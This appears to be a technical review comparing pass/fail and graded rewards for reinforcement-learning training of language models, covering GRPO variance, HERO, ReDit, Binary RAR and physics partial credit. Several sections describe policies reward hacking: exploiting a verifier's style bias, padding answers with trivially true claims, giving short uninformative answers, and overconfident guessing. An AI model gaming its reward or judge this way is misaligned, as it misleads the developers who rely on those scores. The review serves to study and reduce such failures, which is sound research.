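These results do not count against pass/fail rewards in general, because binarization can increase reward variance on prompts of middling difficulty, though it can reduce it on very easy or very hard ones. The variance of a reward between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, which pass/fail reaches at a pass rate of 50%. A continuous score with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a variance of 0.04, and a pass/fail reward has more than that at any pass rate between about 4% and 96%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation should also offset much of the slowdown wherever the scores differ at all, although it also magnifies very small differences between scores.

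Viswanathan and colleagues reply that the source of the variance matters more than the amount. With $u$ for true quality, the standard decomposition of variance makes this exact:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \mathrm{Var}\big[\mathbb{E}[r \mid u]\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}[r \mid u]\big]$$

The first term is variance between quality levels, and the second is variance among equally good responses. In their two-level model with uniform noise, if good and bad responses are equally common, the raw score has a variance of 0.25 between levels and 0.083 within them. A pass mark at 0.5 keeps the variance between levels and removes the variance within them. With more than two levels of quality, it would also remove some of the variance between levels, which is useful.

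Razin and colleagues' own experiments support this reply. One public reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in the proxy reward. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

### Changes that pass/fail verdicts hide

Developers also use verdicts to check whether a policy or judge is drifting during training. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, models each verdict as a comparison between an unreported score and a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 0.6 and a change doubles every score's distance from it. A score of 0.7 becomes 0.8 and still passes, while a score of 0.4 becomes 0.2 and still fails. No verdict changes, so no pass/fail statistic can detect the stretch, even one that combines the verdicts on several criteria. But if the judge also reports "partly met" for scores between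 0.3 and 0.6, the failing response falls below "partly met". Cole proves that for normally distributed scores, a third grade is enough to reveal any such stretch.

Cole then fitted this model to verdicts from a judge that graded maths and science answers on seven criteria, and stretched the scores on one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. None of the 14 stretches could be detected from the pass/fail verdicts. With three grades and 1,024 responses, a statistical test would have detected each one at least 96.5% of the time. However, the test was given the exact score distributions before and after the change, which a developer would not have.

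Even continuous scores cannot distinguish a change in style from a real improvement if both raise the scores on all criteria in the same proportions. Cole constructed two policies whose grades matched exactly, although their accuracy differed by 18 points under the model. However, the construction was artificial, searches found no naturally occurring change that was completely hidden, and the model did not fit medical conversations.

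Cole recommends giving the middle grade a reward of half a point. A developer who wants the middle grade only for monitoring could record it and still train on pass or fail. This may be safer where the middle grade is unreliable, as StepFun found it to be when grading research reports.

### Many policies with the same top score

A policy that repeats one passing answer earns the same top reward as one that gives many different passing answers. Dymetman links this to a common result of training on verifiers, in which the model is right more often on a single attempt but its chance of being right at least once in many attempts suffers, sometimes falling below its level before training. For example, a policy that solves each of two problems on 30% of attempts has a 99.7% chance of solving each one within 16 attempts. If training makes it always solve one and never the other, its average single-attempt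 accuracy rises from 30% to 50%, but its average success rate within 16 attempts falls from 99.7% to 50%.

A KL penalty favours variety but does not guarantee it. In Dymetman's example, where three of the five possible answers pass, the repetitive policy passes slightly more often than the varied one, so it scores higher at any KL coefficient below about 0.064, including the 0.04 that *DeepSeekMath* used.

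A finer score would break the tie between passing responses but wouldn't restore variety. If one response scores higher than all the others, the policy with the highest average reward always gives that response. A pass/fail reward lets the policy vary its passing responses without losing reward, but the KL penalty or another part of the objective has to encourage that variety.

### Rewarded guessing

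A reward for correct answers gives a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer, and it gives "I don't know" as little as a wrong answer. Guessing with a 5% chance of success therefore always pays more than admitting ignorance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the policy state its confidence $q$, between 0 and 1, and train it on

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the average reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The policy thus gains by stating its confidence honestly, and it still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A 5% guess earns 0.0025 on average with honest confidence and −0.90 with full confidence.

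A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but it is unbounded, and the best average reward for an answer with probability $p$ of being correct becomes $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. This is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong and −0.19 for one with an even chance of being right. If a policy has less than about a 65% chance of getting a question right, it could therefore do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence than by trying.

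Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

| | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
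| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that always claimed certainty would get the errors of 0.37 and 0.46, because its answers were wrong 37% and 46% of the time.

The confidence term makes the reward continuous without relying on a judge's subjective score, because it compares the policy's estimate with the verifier's verdict. It can still be sensitive to group normalization. When all the answers in a group are correct, the most confident one scores highest, and dividing by the standard deviation can turn a difference between 98% and 99% confidence into a full-sized advantage. *AlphaBet* found that this division made forecasting agents' probabilities too extreme. If the verifier has a flaw, training also teaches the policy to assign high confidence to answers that exploit it.

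### Replacing uniform groups

The most direct remedy is to discard uniform groups and sample more prompts until the batch contains only mixed ones. Verma calls this *dynamic sampling*, part of the DAPO algorithm. With groups of eight, finding one mixed group takes about 1.8 tries at a pass rate of 90% and 13 at 99%. The rewards are still pass/fail, so they leave out the judge's small preferences but also real differences among responses that pass.

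*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) instead analyses adding $k$ artificial samples with zero reward to a group of $G$ passing responses. Each pass then gets an advantage of about $\sqrt{k/G}$, or 0.35 for one artificial failure and eight passes. The advantage grows without limit as $k$ increases, but the paper reports that larger advantages do not improve performance. This makes sense because all the passes get the same advantage, so the policy learns to imitate its own successes, as in rejection sampling, but does not learn which is best.

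### HERO: ranking within the pass and fail groups

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, combine a verifier with a reward model in a method called HERO. The verifier first divides the responses to a prompt into passes and fails. The reward model's scores then determine small differences within each set. If $s$ is a response's score, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among responses with the same verdict, the reward is

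$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if the response fails} \\[2ex] 1 - \beta + 2\beta\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon} & \text{if it passes} \end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. This is *stratified normalization*. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, fails earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and passes between 0.95 and 1.05, so a fail can never outscore a pass, however much the reward model likes it. HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

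The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 maths problems, with eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. They used three sets of problems: ones whose answers a rule-based verifier could check, ones where the verifier had failed the sampled answers, and a mixture. Each cell gives average accuracy on easy-to-verify tests, followed by hard-to-verify ones:

| Training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
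|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

Keeping the reward model's scores within the limits set by the verifier was important. Simple weighted sums of the two rewards reached only 55.9 to 58.7 on the easy-to-verify tests, about the same as the verifier alone. Grading failed responses helped more than grading passing ones. Adding grades only to failed responses raised accuracy from 59.4 to 61.4 on the easy-to-verify tests and from 62.2 to 68.4 on a hard-to-verify one. A plausible reason is that failed responses vary more in quality, and some are correct answers that the verifier wrongly rejected.

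HERO does reopen the small differences that pass/fail had closed. In a mixed group of eight with four passes, the highest- and lowest-scoring passes differ in advantage by about 0.2, even if the reward model separated them by only 0.001. In a uniform group, the effect can be much larger. Suppose four responses all pass and the reward model scores them 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83:

| Reward model score | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
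|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HERO reward | 0.950 | 0.983 | 1.017 | 1.050 |
| HERO advantage, with division | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| HERO advantage, without division | −0.050 | −0.017 | 0.017 | 0.050 |

Within a uniform group, stratified normalization only rescales the scores, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes the rescaling. The advantages are therefore the same as in training on the reward model alone, and making $\alpha$ and $\beta$ smaller offers no protection. Consistent with this, HERO beat the reward model alone by only 1.7 and 2.8 points on the hard-to-verify training set, where the verifier failed most responses.

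It is unclear whether HERO's training divided rewards by their group's standard deviation. As Tao and colleagues describe the method, the weight for prompts with varied scores multiplies every reward in a group equally, so the division would cancel it. Yet they report that the weight raised accuracy from 60.8 to 62.0. Either the weight entered the update some other way, or training skipped the division, or the gain was chance. Skipping the division would greatly reduce the influence of uniform groups. Sorting the reward model's scores into clusters first could also help, by treating nearly equal scores as ties.

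The comparison provides little evidence about reward hacking. In a separate test on hard-to-verify problems, training on the reward model alone raised the average reward-model score from below 5 to above 40, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% to almost zero by step 150. Yet the main results list 79.6% on MATH500 for reward-model training on such problems, so that figure probably comes from a checkpoint before the collapse or from another run. Tao and colleagues also checked that the reward model usually scores correct answers above incorrect ones. But HERO uses the verifier to make that distinction, and the check does not show whether the reward model can rank responses with the same verdict.

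### ReDit: adding noise to the verdicts

*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds a random number to each discrete reward before group normalization. In the main experiments, the number is drawn from either a uniform distribution between −0.05 and 0.05 or a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, about 0.03. Eight passing responses then have slightly different rewards, and normalization scales the differences up to full-sized advantages.

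Adding normally distributed noise to the reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 89.07% to 90.76% on school maths and from 48.01% to 52.55% on MATH. Wei and colleagues report that 1,000 training steps with noise matched or beat 9,000 without it, and that Llama and Mistral models also improved. Noise ten times as large was harmful, and noise had no visible effect when the reward was already continuous.

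The noise is unrelated to which response is better because it doesn't depend on what the response contains. In a uniform group, each response is equally likely to get the highest advantage, so the average update is zero and any single update pushes the policy in a random direction. Rad and colleagues derive the same result for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Good and bad responses then have the same average advantage, and the policy only drifts. In mixed groups, the noise has little effect because it is tiny compared with the gap of 1 between a pass and a fail.

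Wei and colleagues explain the faster learning with Razin and colleagues' theorem, adding the variance of the noise to the reward variance. This argument fails because the theorem describes training with exact gradients, and *ReDit* proves that the noise leaves the average gradient unchanged. Such training would therefore take just as long with the noise as without it. Even if the variances could be added, the noise's variance of about 0.0008 would lower the minimum training time by less than 3% at a pass rate of 1% or 99%, which is too little to explain the faster learning.

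The improvement may still be real, since random updates might help a policy leave a region where it has stopped improving. But magnified noise cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy on school maths also rose by 1.56 points with Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. Wei and colleagues also tested other model families because earlier work had found that even random rewards can improve Qwen models.

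ReDit's noise is less harmful than wrong verdicts. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that randomly flipping pass/fail rewards lowers the accuracy that training settles at, although the policy still improves on the reference model. Flips shrink the average reward difference between correct and incorrect responses, whereas zero-mean noise, like ReDit's, does not. ReDit also does not bring back the small differences between responses, because it draws new noise each time and so gives the policy no consistent preference to learn.

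Adding noise to a score before converting it to pass or fail can restore the lost information. Engineers use this technique, called dithering, when they round audio or image signals. Suppose the pass mark is 0.5 and two responses score 0.49 and 0.40. Without noise, both always fail. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, they pass 46% and 16% of the time, so the average reward reflects the difference between them. It would also reflect a 0.01-point bonus from the judge for a compliment, which would raise the first response's pass rate from 46% to 50%.

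## Experiments that compare pass/fail with graded rewards

A controlled test of reward coarseness would train one policy on a judge's scores and another on the same scores converted to pass/fail, and change nothing else. Viswanathan and colleagues came close by comparing raw scores with clustered ones. Most other comparisons also change the judge's instructions, what it checks or how long training lasts, and their results conflict. Pass/fail rewards reduced false statements more and worked better on physics problems, while ratings from 0 to 10 worked slightly better on medical and scientific questions, at least with a good judge.

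### Failing an answer for one false statement

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B to make fewer false statements. Their prompts were real user requests that call for checkable facts, and they collected up to ten web pages for each prompt in advance. For every response, a search program picked the eight most relevant passages, and a 32-billion-parameter model checked whether the response contradicted them. The reward was 1 if the model found no contradictions and 0 otherwise. They call this a *binary retrieval-augmented reward*, or Binary RAR.

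The experiment compared a pass/fail reward with two graded rewards. The first, VeriScore, uses a language model to split the response into separate claims and check each one against retrieved passages. The reward is the share of claims that the passages support. The second is a judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. All three runs used GRPO with eight responses per prompt.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The short questions came with an instruction to answer "I don't know" when unsure. The AlpacaEval column gives length-adjusted win rates, a measure of chat quality.

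| Reward | False claims in long answers (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | AlpacaEval | Average of ten ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Quality rating, 0–10 | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

On long answers, the models trained with the two factuality rewards differed by only 3.1 points in their rate of false claims. They differed more in chat quality, where the model trained with VeriScore lost 12.5 points and the one trained with Binary RAR lost 0.8. The pattern was similar with Qwen3-4B, but the gap in false claims was wider (46.9% with VeriScore, 37.7% with Binary RAR) and the gap on AlpacaEval was narrower (38.4 with VeriScore, 43.0 with Binary RAR).

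Binary RAR shortened answers mainly by removing incorrect claims. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, going from 8.8 to 8.6.

On short questions, the model learned to abstain. It declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions about well-known and obscure subjects, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required an answer, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so it had not lost knowledge. This benefit comes from the reward counting "I don't know" as a pass because it contradicts nothing. Such an answer contains no claims for VeriScore to count, but another graded reward could also give credit for abstaining.

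### What else differed between Binary RAR and VeriScore

A claim that the passages don't mention lowers the VeriScore reward but doesn't affect Binary RAR. In the invented example below, an answer makes 20 claims, of which the passages support 15, contradict 1 and don't mention 4. The last two columns show variants of VeriScore that Chen and colleagues also tried.

| Answer | Binary RAR | VeriScore | VeriScore cut at 0.5 | Share not contradicted |
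|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.95 |
| With ten easy, supported claims added | 0 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.97 |
| With the contradicted claim removed | 1 | 0.79 | 1 | 1.00 |

Under VeriScore, padding this answer raises its score more than correcting its mistake does. This matches what Chen and colleagues saw in the trained model, which tended to write general, trivially true statements instead of informative details.

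Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found the same incentive in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* when they retrained FactGRPO, a method whose reward also counts supported claims. The reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. Such claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, but also in up to 46% of those from the other long-answer methods they tested, so there is no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the incentive. Their run had only a tenth of the original method's training.

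The runs also differed in length. Chen and colleagues stopped a run if any ability test fell by more than 10%, and VeriScore training ended at 1,000 steps, while the other runs typically lasted 2,000. The shorter training may explain why VeriScore removed fewer false claims, but it cannot explain the loss of chat quality, which was already large after half as many steps.

### Changing one part of the reward at a time

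Further runs by Chen and colleagues help to separate the effect of the number of grades from that of the checking method. In one, they made VeriScore pass/fail with a cutoff of 0.5. The policy still became worse at open-ended chat, so using two grades was not enough to prevent the decline. They concluded that the reward remained sensitive to style. However, this cutoff passes an answer when half of its claims are unsupported, so the run tested a more lenient standard as well as a coarser one. A cutoff that required support for every claim would have been closer to Binary RAR.

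In another run, the reward was the share of claims that the passages did not contradict. This removed the penalty for claims the passages didn't mention. However, the policy learned to write correct statements that were less relevant to the prompt, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

One run kept Binary RAR's verifier but had it give a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a pass/fail verdict. The policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. The two prompts gave almost identical instructions for judging facts, so this run is the best evidence in the paper that finer grades can themselves cause harm.

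However, the rating prompt asked a different question from the pass/fail prompt. It asked how confident the verifier was that the response contained no error, and any score from 8 to 10 meant "very confident". Two responses with no detectable error could therefore score 8 and 10, and group normalization would then favor the second. A style that raises the verifier's confidence is enough to earn those extra points. A rating based on the number or seriousness of errors might have worked better, and a cleaner test would have converted the same 0–10 ratings to pass/fail.

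With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the policy learned to exploit binary RAR too, by giving very short, uninformative answers, which lowered its AlpacaEval score. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. The main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without such a loss, so the safe value seems to vary between set-ups. Binary RAR favors short answers because it requires every claim to be right. If each claim is independently correct 95% of the time, an answer with 14 claims passes 49% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 21% of the time.

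A stronger KL penalty does not always reduce reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1, using a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason before scoring. The policies hacked the reward to a similar degree at every setting, as measured by a stronger judge.

### Partial credit for physics problems

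In physics, a program can check the final answer, which reduces the need for a judge. *Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, which reads both text and diagrams, on 2,268 problems. It sampled 16 responses per problem and normalized rewards within each group. The pass/fail reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference, or was within 1% of it for numerical answers.

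The partial-credit reward also gave 1 for a correct answer. It added 0.10 for a final answer in the required format, 0.15 for recognizable units and 0.20 for a fraction that a program could parse. On some problems it subtracted 0.25 if the answer broke a conservation law. The total could not exceed 1.

The table shows accuracy after 60 training steps, in percent:

| Test | Before training | Partial credit | Pass/fail |
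|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9 | 23.3 | 32.2 |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0 | 19.2 | 25.6 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 39.3 | 40.5 | 45.4 |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 35.3 | 37.7 | 37.0 |
| PhyX, multiple choice | 73.7 | 78.3 | 78.0 |

Pass/fail scored clearly higher on three of the four open-ended tests, and the two rewards were about equal on the fourth and on multiple-choice questions. The largest gap, 8.9 points on PhysReason, is the least reliable, because scores on that test had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across three pass/fail runs with different random seeds. On the two olympiad tests, the standard deviations were only 1.5 and 1.7 points, so the gaps of 4.9 and 6.4 points are harder to attribute to chance. But there was only one partial-credit run, so how much its results would vary is unknown.

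Yang explains the result by arguing that partial credit mostly taught the policy which wrong answers to prefer. Under group normalization, partial credit matters only when it changes how responses compare with one another. It did so for 14.3% of the pairs within groups, and 87% of those were pairs of wrong answers, which a pass/fail reward treats as equal.

An example in the paper has eight responses to a problem whose answer is 19.6 newtons, four of them correct. The advantages in brackets come from applying the GRPO formula to the rewards:

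| Response | Final answer | Pass/fail | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct responses | 19.6 | 1 (1.00) | 1.00 (0.96) |
| Wrong, with units and a fraction | 42.0 | 0 (−1.00) | 0.45 (−0.45) |
| Wrong, with a fraction only | 42.0 | 0 (−1.00) | 0.30 (−0.83) |
| Wrong, with units only | 19.8 | 0 (−1.00) | 0.25 (−0.96) |
| No final answer | – | 0 (−1.00) | 0.00 (−1.59) |

The response that answered 19.8 was off by only about 1%, but both responses that answered 42.0 scored higher because they contained a fraction. If a group consisted of only the four failed responses, the best-formatted response that answered 42.0 would get an advantage of 1.23, and training would reinforce it. With a pass/fail reward, that group would have no effect on training.

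Yang also argues that partial credit weakens the contrast between right and wrong answers, but this seems to matter much less. By the paper's approximation, partial credit lowers the average advantage of a correct response from 1.00 to 0.97 when half the responses are correct.

The experiment is good evidence against rewarding the form of an answer, but it provides little evidence about rewarding partly correct physics, because almost none of the extra credit depended on that. Verma generally favours continuous rewards for hard problems, and recommends that a response should have to get closer to the right answer to earn more reward anywhere in the range. A reward that gave 19.8 a higher score than 42.0 would come closer to meeting that condition.

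The same problem affects a smaller comparison in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025). After 200 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 40% of 100 school maths problems when trained with a mostly pass/fail reward and 28% when trained with a continuous one. Two schedules that moved from one reward to the other both reached 33%. The continuous reward gave credit for numerical closeness, but also for length, mathematical symbols and text to which the model assigned high probability. The mostly pass/fail reward included a small bonus for format, so it had more than two values. Each reward was tested in only one run, and with 100 test problems the 12-point gap is less than two standard errors.

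### True/False verdicts against ratings from 0 to 10

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found an advantage for finer grades. A judge graded each item in Gunjal and colleagues' medical and science rubrics separately, either as True or False or from 0 to 10. In both cases the reward was the weighted sum of all the item grades, so even True/False grades produced a graded reward.

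They trained two policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, using GRPO with eight responses per question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. A still stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies on two medical and two science tests, giving 16 comparisons. The policies trained with ratings had the higher average in 10 of them, including 7 of the 8 with the stronger judge.

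The differences were small. With the stronger judge, ratings improved the test score by an average of 1.1 points out of 100. Only three of the seven wins were larger than the sum of the two averages' standard deviations. The 16 comparisons aren't independent, because each trained policy was scored on two tests.

The two prompts differed in another way. The True/False prompt asked for an explanation before the verdict, while the rating prompt asked for the score first. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on True/False verdicts given before the explanation, which makes a fairer comparison possible:

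| Ratings compared with | Weaker judge: wins, average difference | Stronger judge: wins, average difference |
|---|---|---|
| True/False, explanation first | 3 of 8, +0.35 points | 7 of 8, +1.10 points |
| True/False, verdict first | 0 of 8, −1.49 points | 7 of 8, +1.05 points |

When the order was matched, ratings were worse in every comparison with the weaker judge and better in nearly every comparison with the stronger one. A plausible explanation is that the 3-billion-parameter judge could not use the extra grades reliably, so they added more error than information.

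Ratings reduced the share of tied responses in all eight training settings. With True/False verdicts, 26% to 38% of response pairs tied, but only 3% to 8% of groups had the same reward for every response, because the reward added up many items. If finer grades helped by breaking ties, they must have done so mostly within groups that already provided some signal.

The stronger judge's ratings were less accurate than its True/False verdicts in all four settings, as measured by agreement with a panel of three larger models. The two accuracy figures are hard to compare, however, because a rating one point away from the panel's average counted as 90% correct, while a wrong True/False verdict counted as zero.

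In another test with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a judge of the same size, training on ratings gave better results in three of four comparisons. The comparisons use each run's best score at any point in training, so they would not show a later decline.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure reward hacking. The final grader was stronger than the training judges and could catch some of their mistakes, but it also scored responses item by item against a rubric, so a policy could still have improved its score by writing longer, less useful answers that met more items.

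### A graded reward for search queries

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, also favour a graded reward. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions as search queries. The pass/fail reward checked whether the top three search results contained the answer. The graded reward combined two scores. One depended on how many results contained the answer and how high they ranked, with deductions for queries that dropped key words or were badly formed. The other came from a judge that scored each of four criteria from 0 to 2, using a rubric based on experts' assessments of about 100 queries.

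The pass/fail reward varied within only 6.5% of groups, while the graded reward varied within 44%. Training with the graded reward improved the share of questions with an answer in the top three results by up to 6%, and a measure of how high the first answer ranked by up to 6.7%.

Under the pass/fail reward, about 18% of groups contained only failures. If that figure and the 6.5% come from the same runs, roughly three-quarters of groups contained only passes, and the graded reward helped mainly by distinguishing good queries from better ones. The pass/fail reward could not do this because an answer in third place earned as much as one in first.

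The experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of grades, because the graded reward measured qualities that the pass/fail reward did not, and only the graded runs replaced uniform groups with new samples. Bansal and colleagues could have separated these effects by applying the same resampling to both rewards.

### What could explain the disagreement

The studies differ in several ways that could matter:

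| Comparison | Better reward | Judge or verifier | Policy size (billions of parameters) | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR and VeriScore | Pass/fail | 32-billion-parameter model with web pages | 4 and 8 | False claims and overall quality |
| Physics problems | Pass/fail | Program that compares final answers | 8 | Correct answers |
| True/False and 0–10 | 0–10, with the stronger judge | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B | 1.5 and 1.7 | Rubric score |
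| Search queries | Graded | Search results plus a judge | 1.7 | Position of the answer in search results |

Judge strength explains the split within Zhang and colleagues' results. It also fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that policies exploited a weak judge much more than a strong one. But Chen and colleagues' verifier was a fairly capable model with access to web pages, and a policy still exploited its ratings. The judge's strength relative to the policy may matter more. The studies that found graded rewards better trained the smallest policies, which may be less able to find a judge's weaknesses.

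Longer training gives a policy more chances to find the judge's quirks. Binary RAR training produced 128 responses per step, or about 256,000 over 2,000 steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues' statistics on tied rewards cover only the first 80 steps. Finer grades could help early by speeding up learning, then do harm once the policy has learned those quirks. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a weak judge, quality also fell only late in training. This account does not fit the physics result, where partial credit was already behind at step 60 because the extra terms rewarded the wrong thing from the start.

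Another possibility is that a reward works best when its scale matches the property it measures. Pass/fail rewards would then fit whether a physics answer is correct or a statement contradicts a source, while graded rewards would fit how fully a medical answer covers a rubric item or how high a search result ranks. On this view, Binary RAR suits open-ended writing because it scores a yes/no property of the text, even though the text's overall quality is a matter of degree. The failed rating run supports this, because its scale measured the verifier's confidence in a yes/no fact rather than a quality that comes in degrees.

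The choice of final test can also decide which reward appears better. VeriScore did nearly as well as Binary RAR on false claims in long answers, and the damage it caused appeared only in tests of chat quality. Factuality scores can favour a policy that says almost nothing. In Amatya and colleagues' replication, the method with the highest share of supported claims in biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims per answer, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model. Rubric scores can instead favour a policy that says too much, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge. Zhang and colleagues tested their policies only with rubrics, so the policies may have met more of the listed items without writing better answers.
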